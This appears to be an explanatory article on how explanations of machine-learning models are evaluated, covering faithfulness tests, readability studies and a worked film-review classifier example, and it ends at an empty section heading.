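# Faithfulness, human interpretability and human agreement as separate criteria for judging model explanations

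## Model explanations and the terms used to judge them

A model explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. The model might sort film reviews into positive and negative, score loan applicants or answer questions in a chat window. The explanation might be a few highlighted words, a rule, a heat map laid over a photograph or a paragraph of prose. People need explanations because these models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and there are far too many of them to inspect. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and uses roughly 10 billion arithmetic operations to label a single picture.

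Even highly accurate models need explanations. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Neural networks beat older methods by a wide margin, but the training data contained a misleading pattern: patients with a history of asthma died less often. These patients were at higher risk, but survived because hospitals treated them faster and more attentively. A model that learned this pattern could be dangerous to use in a hospital even if it scored well on past records.

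Explanations are also becoming a legal requirement. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer has a right to an explanation that makes it possible to understand and challenge the decision.

An explanation of a model's output can fail in three ways. It can misdescribe what the model did, describe the model correctly in a form nobody can follow, or be accurate and clear but cite a reason no person would have given. Researchers have a separate criterion for each failure (faithfulness, human interpretability and human agreement, respectively), but many of the terms they use overlap in meaning.

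### Forms of explanation

The most common form of explanation identifies the parts of the input that mattered to the decision. A highlight marks these words or image regions, while an attribution gives each one a numerical score. In Camburu's example, a model reads "The movie was very good." and predicts four stars out of five. A highlight would mark "very" and "good", while an attribution might give "good" a score of 3 and "very" a score of 1. These scores add up to the prediction. Many attribution methods are designed to produce scores that sum to the prediction minus the model's output for an empty input, such as an all-black image. A score with the opposite sign to the prediction means that the word counted against it. Image attributions are usually shown as heat maps. One way to make a heat map is to cover part of the image, run the network again, and record how much the output changes.

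A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the original. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of one input, collects the original model's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model is easy to read, but it approximates the original only for inputs similar to that one. Other methods try to imitate the whole network. DeepRED turns a neural network into a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions. According to Gilpin and colleagues, its trees closely match the original network but can grow quite large, which makes them harder to read.

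Explanations can also be written in sentences. To train models to write them, Camburu and her collaborators collected about 570,000 explanations written by people. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A woman is walking her dog in the park" implies that a person is in the park, and the written explanation is that a woman is a person and that walking in the park means being there. People can read such explanations without any training. But a model that learns to produce the reasons people give does not necessarily learn to report its own computation. The same concern applies to self-explanations, the reasons that today's language models write for their own answers.

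A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Because this text can influence the answer, readers tend to take it as a record of how the model got there. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) compares the steps that look important in this text with the steps that actually affect the outcome. Using the text alone to identify the steps that affect the outcome worked reasonably well when the model's answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

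Less common methods explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that most influenced it, or by measuring how much a concept, such as curls, affected an image classifier's decision.

### Explanations after the fact and explanations built in

Post-hoc methods, such as LIME, explain a trained model without changing it, so its accuracy stays the same. Some only need to send the model inputs and read its outputs, while others need access to its internals.

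The alternative is to build the explanation into the model. In one design that Camburu describes, one module selects a few words from the text, and a second module makes the prediction from those words alone. The selected words serve as the explanation.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, modified language models such as BERT so that word scores account for the whole output. They treat the output of an ordinary network for an input x as approximately W(x)x + b(x), where the weights W and the leftover term b both change with the input. The first term can be divided into a score for each word, but those scores omit the leftover term, which can't be divided neatly in the same way. They therefore removed the bias terms that create the leftover and retrained the models. BERT's accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point on news topic classification and hate speech detection,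 and by 4.21 points on film reviews.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against assuming that a built-in explanation is true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language), they argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same checks as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which many networks weight some words more heavily than others. Researchers had treated attention weights as a ready-made explanation until several studies cast doubt on this practice. In the two-module design, a user can see which words the first module selected, but the selection does not show how that module, itself a neural network, chose them.

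### Five terms and their synonyms

| Term | Meaning | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output | Fidelity, reliability, descriptive accuracy |
| Human interpretability | How well people can read, follow and use an explanation | Readability, understandability, legibility |
| Human agreement | How closely an explanation matches the reasons people give for the same answer | None in common use |
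| Plausibility | How convincing an explanation is to people | Persuasiveness |
| Explainability | An umbrella term with no settled definition | Interpretability, transparency |

Most of the confusion over names already existed in 2020, when Jacovi and Goldberg described it in a footnote. They report that other authors call readability "human-interpretability" and plausibility "persuasiveness", and that faithfulness has several near-synonyms. They add that authors who write only "explainability" often assume that the explanation is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions of faithfulness and plausibility.

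The most important clash in usage is over "plausibility". *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, uses "understandability" as another name for plausibility and says an explanation should be both understandable and convincing. This combines two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg's terms keep separate. If a bank's software reported that it refused a loan because the applicant's surname begins with B, everyone would understand the explanation, but almost nobody would find it a convincing reason. Wang and colleagues avoid combining the two by defining human interpretability and human agreement separately, and by asking annotators how well they understood each explanation and how much they agreed with it.

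Human agreement and plausibility are more closely related, and researchers often use one to measure the other. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe the usual procedure, in which annotators highlight the words that justify the correct answer and a score measures how far the model's highlights overlap with theirs. But people can find a reason convincing even if they would never have thought of it, so low overlap does not prove that an explanation is implausible. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that plausibility is an incentive of the person or system giving the explanation, not a property of the explanation itself. People explain things to teach, to check someone's understanding, to assign blame or to persuade.

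Of the five terms, "explainability" has the least settled meaning. Lyu and colleagues define it intuitively as the extent to which someone can present a model's internal mechanics in terms that a human understands, but they acknowledge that the field has no established technical definition. They attribute this to uncertainty about what counts as internal mechanics and which human is meant. For example, a diagram of the signals flowing between a network's layers may be clear to the network's developer but meaningless to a customer.

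Other authors define "explainability" in incompatible ways. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) describes a distinction due to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who uses "interpretability" for models simple enough in form for people to observe their workings and "explainability" for auxiliary models that account for a black box from outside. Gilpin and colleagues hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that an interpretable model is explainable only if its account is also complete. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) defines explainability as the understanding the user has actually reached, so it depends partly on the user. Wang and colleagues use the term for faithfulness and human interpretability combined.

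"Completeness" also has more than one meaning. Gilpin and colleagues use it to mean that a description is accurate and lets people anticipate the system's behaviour, which is close to faithfulness. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) uses it for one of two parts of fidelity, that the explanation contains enough information to compute the output. The other part is soundness, which means that what the explanation contains is true of the model. The survey also divides interpretability into clarity (a single unambiguous rationale that stays similar for similar cases) and parsimony (a compact form).

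### One film review, three explanations

A classifier small enough to check by hand can show how the three criteria differ. The one used here is based on a real model that Wang and Culotta (2020) trained on sentences from film reviews in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. The model ignores word order, counts the words and gives each a weight. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "spielberg". Many of the director Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, so his name often appears alongside praise, though it doesn't express praise itself. Similarly, "seagal", from the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, had a larger negative weight than "failure". Larger networks can learn such associations too. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) finds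 "Spielberg" grouped with genuinely positive words in RoBERTa, a neural language model.

The hand-sized version has a vocabulary of 30,000 words. "Spielberg" has a weight of +2.0, "superb" +0.5 and "dull" −0.5, and every other word has a weight of 0. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a review to get a sum s. It then passes s through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

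p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The review reads "Superb Spielberg film, dull ending". Its sum is 0.5 + 2.0 + 0 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.0, and the logistic function turns 2.0 into a probability of 0.881 that the review is positive. Consider three explanations of that result:

- Explanation A highlights "Spielberg".
- Explanation B highlights "superb".
- Explanation C is the full table of weights, all 30,000 rows.

C is the most faithful explanation because, together with the logistic function, it reproduces every prediction the classifier makes. A omits two words that contributed to the sum, but their contributions cancel exactly, and the name it marks supplies the entire 2.0. B correctly marks "superb", which added 0.5, but "dull" subtracted the same amount, and B omits the name, which decided the result. Researchers measure such differences by deleting the highlighted words and running the model again.

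Ranking the explanations by human interpretability reverses the order. The reader has to take in only a single word for A or B, but 30,000 rows for C. A patient reader could sort the table in this toy case and find that only three rows matter, but that would rarely be true of a classifier trained on real reviews. Bigger models have the same difficulty, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a faithful account of a network's internal circuit can be too large to understand. The judges in the Austrian credit case similarly held that a complex mathematical formula by itself is not a concise and intelligible explanation. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that mathematical methods can condense such a formula into something a consumer, or at least an expert, can follow, and that withholding the formula prevents this. A table like C may therefore be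 worth having even if the person it concerns never reads it.

B easily does best on human agreement. People asked which word makes the review positive will say "superb", because a director's name doesn't express an opinion of the film. C approaches one of two extremes described by Lyu and colleagues, a copy of all the model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. B approaches the other, a copy of the reasons people gave for their own judgments, which would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

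Explanation A is not the single best on any of the three criteria. It is less exact than C, no easier to read than B, and most people would reject it as a reason for calling a film good. Yet a user with only ten seconds to read would learn from A, but not from B or C, that a famous name had influenced the classifier.

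## Faithfulness to the model's own reasoning

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output. It is easy to check for the film classifier because the classifier only adds up weights. A neural network's developers can also record every step of its arithmetic, but researchers have no agreed way to compare that record with an explanation that highlights a word. Jacovi and Goldberg ask what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes.

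Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded tense and number although neither was relevant to the task. People can't supply the correct explanation either, since anyone who already knew how the model decided wouldn't need one. Researchers therefore test an explanation indirectly, by checking something else that would have to be true if it were accurate. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls such tests proxies and notes that they rest on different assumptions. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), without true attributions to compare against, the scores usually give only a rough idea of how explanation methods compare.

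Explanations are also ambiguous. A highlight on "Spielberg" might mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word alone is enough to produce it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that requiring explanations to be accurate does not specify which of these readings to test. Attribution scores are ambiguous too. A score of 2.0 might predict how far the output falls without the word, or it might only rank the word above one with a score of 0.5.

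### Three assumptions behind the tests

In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the existing tests by what they took for granted and found three assumptions, which they named without endorsing.

The **model assumption** is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although their outputs always match, and an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption, using sorting algorithms as a counterexample. One program may swap neighbouring items until none is out of order, while another splits the list, sorts the halves and merges them. Both return the same sorted list, but a true description of how one works would be false of the other. The example undermines the inference from equal outputs to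 equal reasoning, but not the inference from different outputs to different reasoning, so a mismatch between explanation and model is still evidence of unfaithfulness.

Under the **prediction assumption**, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations of near-identical cases should then be near-identical too. Lyu and colleagues imagine a counterexample in which two photographs of cats differ only in fur length. A classifier could label both "cat" with equal confidence, yet recognise one by its body shape and the other by its ears. They also cite experiments in which text models gave sentences of similar meaning the same label for different reasons.

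The **linearity assumption** is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If it holds, a heat map can be faithful, and deleting the parts it marks is a fair way to check. The film classifier fits the assumption exactly because it adds up its weights, but many tasks don't fit it. Sun describes a fact-checking case where a claim and its supporting evidence both mention the Rodney King riots. "Rodney" in the claim supports the verdict only because the same name occurs in the evidence, and a separate score for each word can't express that.

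### Rebuilding the model's output from the explanation

The most direct test applies to explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a decision tree that imitates a network. Researchers run the model and the surrogate on the same inputs and measure how far the outputs differ. Chen, Subhash and colleagues, in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, write the average error as

error = (1/n) × Σ L(f(x), E(x))

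where n is the number of inputs, f(x) is the model's output, E(x) is the output that the explanation implies and L is a penalty for the difference. Explanation C, the full table of weights, has an error of zero on every review. The sorting example shows the limit of this test, since a surrogate could match every output and still get there by another route.

An attribution implies how the model's output should change when the input changes. Infidelity measures the error in that prediction. The tester alters the input, adds up the attribution scores for whatever changed, and compares the total with the actual change in the model's output. Infidelity is the average squared error over many alterations, so lower is better.

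Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turn attributions into predictors. For each feature, they collect the scores from many training cases, average them within 20 ranges of the feature's value, and join the averages into a curve. To predict the model's output for an unseen case, they read one value off each curve and add them up. They fit only a constant. Earlier researchers trained a second model on the explanations, but a capable model can learn things that the explanations never contained. It can also exploit wording that gives away the label. Lyu and colleagues note that, in the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a written explanation containing "not" very probably goes with the label "contradiction".

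Selbæk and Hammer ran their test on 13 real datasets and nine artificial designs. Two of the methods were partial dependence plots, which show the model's average prediction at each value of a feature, and SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. Partial dependence did slightly better when the features were statistically independent, as the theory predicts. On real data, where features tend to move together, SHAP led. Even a test this direct therefore gives no fixed ranking of methods. (Forward simulation is the version in which people do the predicting.)

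### Removing the highlighted words

Erasure tests suit highlights. They run the model on the highlighted words alone, and then on everything except those words. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give the two resulting scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, in a form that runs from 0 to 1:

Suff = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(highlight only))

Comp = max(0, p(full) − p(highlight removed))

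Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the class it originally predicted. A faithful highlight should score high on both Suff and Comp. For the review "Superb Spielberg film, dull ending", p(full) is 0.881. Explanation A keeps only "Spielberg", which has a weight of 2.0. The probability stays at 0.881, so Suff is 1.0. Removing "Spielberg" leaves weights that sum to zero, so the probability falls to 0.5 and Comp is 0.381. Explanation B keeps only "superb", which gives a probability of 0.622. Suff is then 1 − (0.881 − 0.622), or 0.742 when calculated from the unrounded probabilities. Removing "superb" leaves weights that sum to 1.5 and a probability of 0.818, so Comp is 0.063.

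| Highlight | p(highlight only) | p(highlight removed) | Suff | Comp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Spielberg" | 0.881 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.381 |
| B: "superb" | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.742 | 0.063 |
| "Superb Spielberg" | 0.924 | 0.378 | 1.0 | 0.503 |
| The whole review | 0.881 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.381 |

A beats B on both scores, as it should. Marking the entire review earns a perfect Suff score, so the scores mean little unless the highlights are of similar length. Researchers often rank the words by importance and average the scores over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words.

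In an additive classifier like this one, Suff and Comp can never rank two highlights in strictly opposite order, because a larger summed weight can't lower either score. In real models, the two scores can diverge. Carton and colleagues found a Wikipedia comment that contained two personal attacks, only one of which an annotator had marked. The marked words had a Suff of 1.0 but a Comp of 0.001, because the other attack was enough to keep the prediction unchanged. The opposite happened with a pair of sentences in which a man "sits" on a couch and is "laying" down on it. Those two words had a Comp of 0.999 but a Suff of 0.002, so the prediction depended on them but they were not enough to produce it. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) treats high sufficiency with low comprehensiveness as a warning sign, because the quoted evidence supports the label but the model could have reached it from other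 cues.

### Randomising the model's weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing an explanation method by replacing the model's trained weights with random numbers, producing the explanation again for the same input, and comparing it with the original. Replacing the weights erases what the network learned, so an explanation of what it learned should change. A companion test trains the network on shuffled labels, so that it has no real relationship between inputs and labels to learn. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) report in *Back to the Baseline* that these tests revealed image explanation methods whose heat maps depended only on the picture and not on the network.

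A program that produced explanation B by looking up each word in a dictionary of praise would highlight "superb" whatever the classifier's weights were, so it would rightly fail the weight randomisation test. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a program that highlighted one of the review's five words at random would usually pick a different word the second time and pass. Lyu and colleagues think weight randomisation is more sensible than demanding identical explanations for models with identical outputs, but they consider passing it only a necessary condition.

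*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a milder check, still in common use, that adds random noise to a network's layers and measures how much the attribution changes. Such checks take a lot of computation, and the study used only 100 images for this one, compared with 1,000 for its faithfulness scores.

### Stability under small changes to the input

Stability tests keep the model fixed and alter the input slightly. One standard measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation that any alteration up to a chosen size r can cause:

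max-sensitivity = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

As Chen and colleagues explain, a few odd points can determine this maximum, so some researchers take the average change instead. A more serious flaw is that the measure counts every change in an explanation against it, even though an explanation should change when the alteration changes the model's output. Replacing "superb" with "splendid" in the film review makes little difference to a reader, but "splendid" has a weight of 0 in the classifier, so the sum drops to 1.5 and the probability to 0.818. An attribution that stayed the same after this replacement would be wrong.

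Later versions avoid this by comparing only inputs that receive similar outputs. They still rely on the prediction assumption, and the example of the two cats is still evidence against it. Text raises a further difficulty because a word can't be changed by a small amount, and adding noise to its internal representation can produce something that corresponds to no word. Lyu and colleagues advise against using stability to judge faithfulness, though they think stable explanations may be easier for people to follow.

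### Consistency and sufficiency across many inputs

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, check an explanation against other inputs instead of altering one. They imagine a classifier that names the habitat in a landscape photograph and explains the answer "savannah" with "contains a zebra". Their two measures are both probabilities:

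- **Consistency** is the probability that another photograph with the explanation "contains a zebra" also gets the label "savannah".
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that another photograph with a zebra in it gets that label, even if the system explains that photograph differently, for example with "contains a baobab tree".

Unlike the Suff of the erasure tests, this sufficiency involves no deletion, so every input is a natural one. Explanation A can be treated as the rule "contains 'Spielberg'" and B as "contains 'superb'". A review needs five uses of "dull" to outweigh "Spielberg", so A's sufficiency will be close to 1 in any ordinary collection. Two uses are enough to outweigh "superb", so B's sufficiency depends on how many reviews mix praise and complaint. In a collection of rave reviews, it would also reach 1.

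Dasgupta and colleagues accept that faithfulness in practice depends on the data. North American users of an animal recogniser lose little if its explanations overlook marsupials, whereas Australian users would be misled, so a system may need a new assessment in each place people use it.

An explanation method would be perfectly consistent if it gave every input a unique explanation, because no two inputs could then conflict. The paper proves that nobody can verify faithfulness from examples unless many inputs share an explanation. It also proves that SHAP is perfectly consistent and LIME is not. SHAP's scores always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with the same scores must have the same output. This doesn't guarantee that the scores give each feature its proper share.

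### Unnatural inputs, baselines and models

Erasure is the most widely used and most criticized of these tests. Deleting words can leave text unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the deleted words mattered. This problem affects language models but not the film classifier, which ignores word order.

Hooker and colleagues responded in 2019 with ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the supposedly important features from both the training and test data, trains a new model, and measures the loss in accuracy. Image classifiers remained fairly accurate even with 90 per cent of the input removed, which suggests that much of the fall in earlier tests occurred because the altered images were unlike those the models had been trained on. Lyu and colleagues object that the retrained network is no longer the model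 that needed explaining. They also discuss making small changes to the words' internal representations, but find that a change of a given size can be harmless for one word and bizarre for another, and conclude that there is no perfect solution for text yet.

With images, the tester can't delete pixels and must replace them with something else, such as black, grey or random noise. This replacement is called the baseline. In a manuscript from June 2024, Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with a ResNet classifier. Changing the baseline changed which methods came out best. Baselines that removed information well also produced the least natural images. A related test, insertion, starts from a blank image and restores the important pixels first. Its rankings looked steadier, but 80 per cent of its score came from images far outside the normal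 range. Picard and colleagues also built a baseline from the network's own internal features, which eased the trade-off between removing information and keeping images natural.

The problem provably exists even for a purely linear model. The film classifier gives "Spielberg" a weight of 2.0 and "superb" a weight of 0.5, so in a review that mentions "Spielberg" once and "superb" six times, the words contribute 2.0 and 3.0 to the sum. Setting each word's count to zero therefore makes "superb" the most important word. Adding the same amount of noise to each count makes "Spielberg" the most important, because the noise changes the sum in proportion to the weights. Both answers are correct, since the first method measures what produced this score and the second measures what the classifier is most sensitive to.

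Scores also depend on the model. Carton and colleagues trained a detector of personal attacks that predicted "no attack" even for an empty text. Annotators had marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one .", and this empty highlight had a sufficiency score of 0.971. In five of six datasets, human highlights had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. Comparing raw scores between models could therefore be very misleading.

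Their remedy is to rescale each score by what the model does with no text:

NormSuff = (Suff − Suff of an empty highlight) / (1 − Suff of an empty highlight)

NormComp = Comp / Comp of a highlight covering the whole text

The film classifier gives an empty review a probability of 0.5, so an empty highlight already has a Suff of 0.619. Rescaling against this baseline lowers Explanation B's Suff from 0.742 to 0.32 and raises its Comp from 0.063 to 0.17. Explanation A scores 1.0 on both. In the Wikipedia data, rescaling showed that the highlights for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty highlight. But rescaling relies on the model's output for an empty text, an unnatural input, and the formulas fail if that output equals the original one. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for another bias.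 Attribution methods differ in how much information their scores cause the test to remove, so a raw comparison can be unfair to some of them.

### How far the tests agree

Tests of faithfulness can contradict each other. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, applied four explanation methods to the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME ranked last on sufficiency but first on a test that counts how many words must be deleted before the model's decision changes. A method that scores words by omitting them one at a time ranked first on sufficiency and last on the deletion test.

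The film review can produce such a reversal too. Suppose attribution P doubles every true contribution, giving "Spielberg" 4, "superb" 1 and "dull" −1, while attribution Q gives them 0.9, 1.0 and −0.5. The top word is "Spielberg" in P and "superb" in Q, so P gets A's scores on a one-word erasure test and wins easily. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual change in the sum when each of the five words is deleted in turn. It is 0.90 for P and 0.29 for Q, so Q wins on this measure, because P ranks the words correctly but gets the sizes of their contributions wrong. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each contradict the other two in this way.

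Recent results are mixed on how often faithfulness measures disagree in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats an older finding by Tomsett and colleagues that several popular measures correlate only weakly. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) studied models that read scanned documents. They applied 17 measures to 13 explanation methods on eight datasets and found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness measures. However, they judged infidelity with a noisy baseline to be unreliable, along with monotonicity, which checks whether the model's confidence rises as features are added back in order of importance.

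Agreement of this kind doesn't prove that the measures are right. Occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the effect, ranked as the most faithful method in the study. Lyu and colleagues had already warned that erasure tests in effect treat an erasure-based explanation as the truth, so these tests favor methods like occlusion.

Another way to judge a test is to give it explanations of known quality. Chan and colleagues counted how often each test rated the output of established methods above random scores. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best, and tests based on flipped decisions did worst. This procedure assumes that the established methods are reasonably faithful, which is partly what the tests are meant to measure. Selbæk and Hammer avoid this assumption by damaging an explanation by a known amount. Infidelity failed when they shuffled the explanation. Complexity and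 sparseness rated damaged explanations above intact ones, which is less surprising because these two measure how concentrated an explanation's scores are, not whether they are true.

Another test is to build a task where it is known which features the model must use. In one design that Lyu and colleagues describe, researchers shuffle the labels of a set of reviews, then change every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. A model that scores perfectly must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation method should highlight them. A method that succeeds on such a simple task may still fail on a natural one.

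The evidence is worse for explanations written in sentences. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two yes-or-no tests on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The two tests disagreed on 36 to 54 per cent of the items, depending on the model. The average was 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) created pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. They made one model treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and the other treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for only one of them. A working faithfulness test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. Each of the seven tests they tried often did no better than chance. Sun trained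 language models to do better on one test of their chains of thought, but the gains did not reliably carry over to other tests.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that some disagreement between tests is inevitable and even legitimate, because the tests check different things. Of the eight they analyse, some check whether attribution scores track changes in the output, others whether the output depends on the marked features, and the rest whether those features are enough to support it. On this view, the test should suit the explanation's purpose. Their example is American credit law, which requires lenders that refuse an applicant to state the principal reasons. Official guidance says that these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

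Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. Their method switches groups of features from the reference values to the applicant's in every possible order, averages the effect of each group, and names the groups with the largest effects. Shanklin and colleagues find that the legal setting supports some of the choices built into this method and leaves others open. The guidance allows two different baselines, either applicants at or just above the passing score or all applicants. The purpose of an explanation can thus narrow the choice of test without settling it, but a test that can't distinguish a shuffled explanation from an intact one is inadequate for any purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several different tests and reporting where they disagree.

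### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Many early studies tested only whether a method was faithful, and usually concluded that it was not after finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because every explanation is an approximation and will depart from what the model did on some inputs, so every method would fail. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for measures of whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or only for some kinds of input within a single task.

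Most of the measures above give a number instead of a verdict, and some evidence suggests this helps. Zaman and Srivastava found that tests with continuous scores were better than yes-or-no tests at picking out the faithful explanation. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports both kinds. Its strict score is the share of inputs for which disturbing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than disturbing the bottom-ranked one. Its graded score compares the full ranking of features with the size of their effects. A method that got only the top and bottom features right would get a perfect strict score, but its graded score would reflect the errors in between.

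A faithfulness score is only useful if people know what counts as enough, and no threshold is generally accepted. Explanation B's Suff of 0.742 is less impressive given that an empty highlight scores 0.619. Averages can also hide the failures that matter most. If one review in a hundred mentions Spielberg, a copy of the classifier's table of weights without the "Spielberg" row still matches the classifier at least 99 per cent of the time. The errors all fall on reviews that name him, the only ones where a user could have discovered the problem. Measuring faithfulness separately for different kinds of input, as Jacovi and Goldberg suggest, is therefore more informative than giving the whole method a single score.

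## Human interpretability, or how well people can understand an explanation

Human interpretability depends on the reader as well as the explanation, so one person can understand an explanation that another cannot. Most customers would not be able to make sense of the film classifier's table of 30,000 weights, but an auditor with a spreadsheet might. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, describes explaining as a two-stage process in which a method produces information about the model's decision and a person then interprets it. Faithfulness concerns the first stage. Interpretation depends partly on how the person already thinks the system works, and the review cites evidence that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with their task and cultural background.

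Researchers use "human interpretability" to mean at least three things. Ease of reading is how little effort an explanation takes to read, usually measured by time. Felt understanding is how well readers believe they have understood the explanation, measured by asking them. Tested understanding is what readers can do with the explanation, such as predicting the model's next output, which they can get wrong even if they read quickly and felt confident.

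### Reading time and the complexity of rules

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied which features of a rule make it slow to read. Their explanations were decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. One rule might be that an alien is sad on rainy weekends, and another that a sad alien wants vegetables and candy, or spices. Participants saw the rules, the alien's circumstances and a recommended meal, and decided whether the meal fitted the rules. A second version replaced meals with medicines. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge, and wrote the rules by hand to control each feature.

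They recruited 600 people online, 100 for each of six experiments. Largely the same team recruited 900 people for a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), and added two tasks. In one, participants chose a suitable meal or medicine themselves. In the other, they judged whether changing one of the alien's circumstances would change its satisfaction with the recommendation.

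Both studies varied the number of lines, the number of items in each rule's conclusion, how often the same condition recurred and the number of new concepts. For example, a line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later rules would then refer to "windy". In half of the cases with new concepts, the researchers left the concept unnamed and spelled out its definition wherever it applied. The table gives the estimated change in response time in seconds, for correct answers only. Each range covers the meal and medicine versions.

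| Change to the rules | 2018 experiments | 2019 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to +3.8 | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| One more item in each conclusion | +1.3 to +1.7 | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to +8.4 | +5.9 to +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |
| One more repeat of a condition | +2.1 to +2.4 | +0.9 to +1.9 |

In the 2019 experiments, going from one new concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added a little under 10 seconds. Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts are the greater burden. The 2018 figures support this less clearly, because eight extra lines added 26 to 30 seconds, while four extra concepts added 18 seconds in the medicine version and 34 in the meal version.

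Participants were faster when they could read a long rule in one place than when part of it was replaced by a name, perhaps because they then had to look for a second line. Both teams had expected names to help, since they make the rules shorter. Repeated conditions each added only a second or two. Lage and colleagues note that designers of rule-learning methods have concentrated on reducing this repetition, and suggest they pay more attention to length and new concepts.

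Few of the changes significantly affected accuracy in 2018, and none did in 2019. Complexity may still be harmful, though. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants took longer on harder rules instead of making mistakes. In pilot studies, time limits had made accuracy much worse. The researchers also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left only 367 of the 900 in the second study. A bank customer in a hurry might well make the errors that these careful readers avoided.

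Satisfaction mostly fell as response time rose, and participants rated longer rules and rules with more concepts as harder to use. Lage and colleagues caution that participants earned a fixed fee, so anything that let them finish sooner also raised their hourly pay.

These experiments are unusually good at isolating how well people understand an explanation, because the rules were true by design and contained everything needed to answer. Explanations of real models may be false or incomplete.

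### Image explanations in the HIVE study

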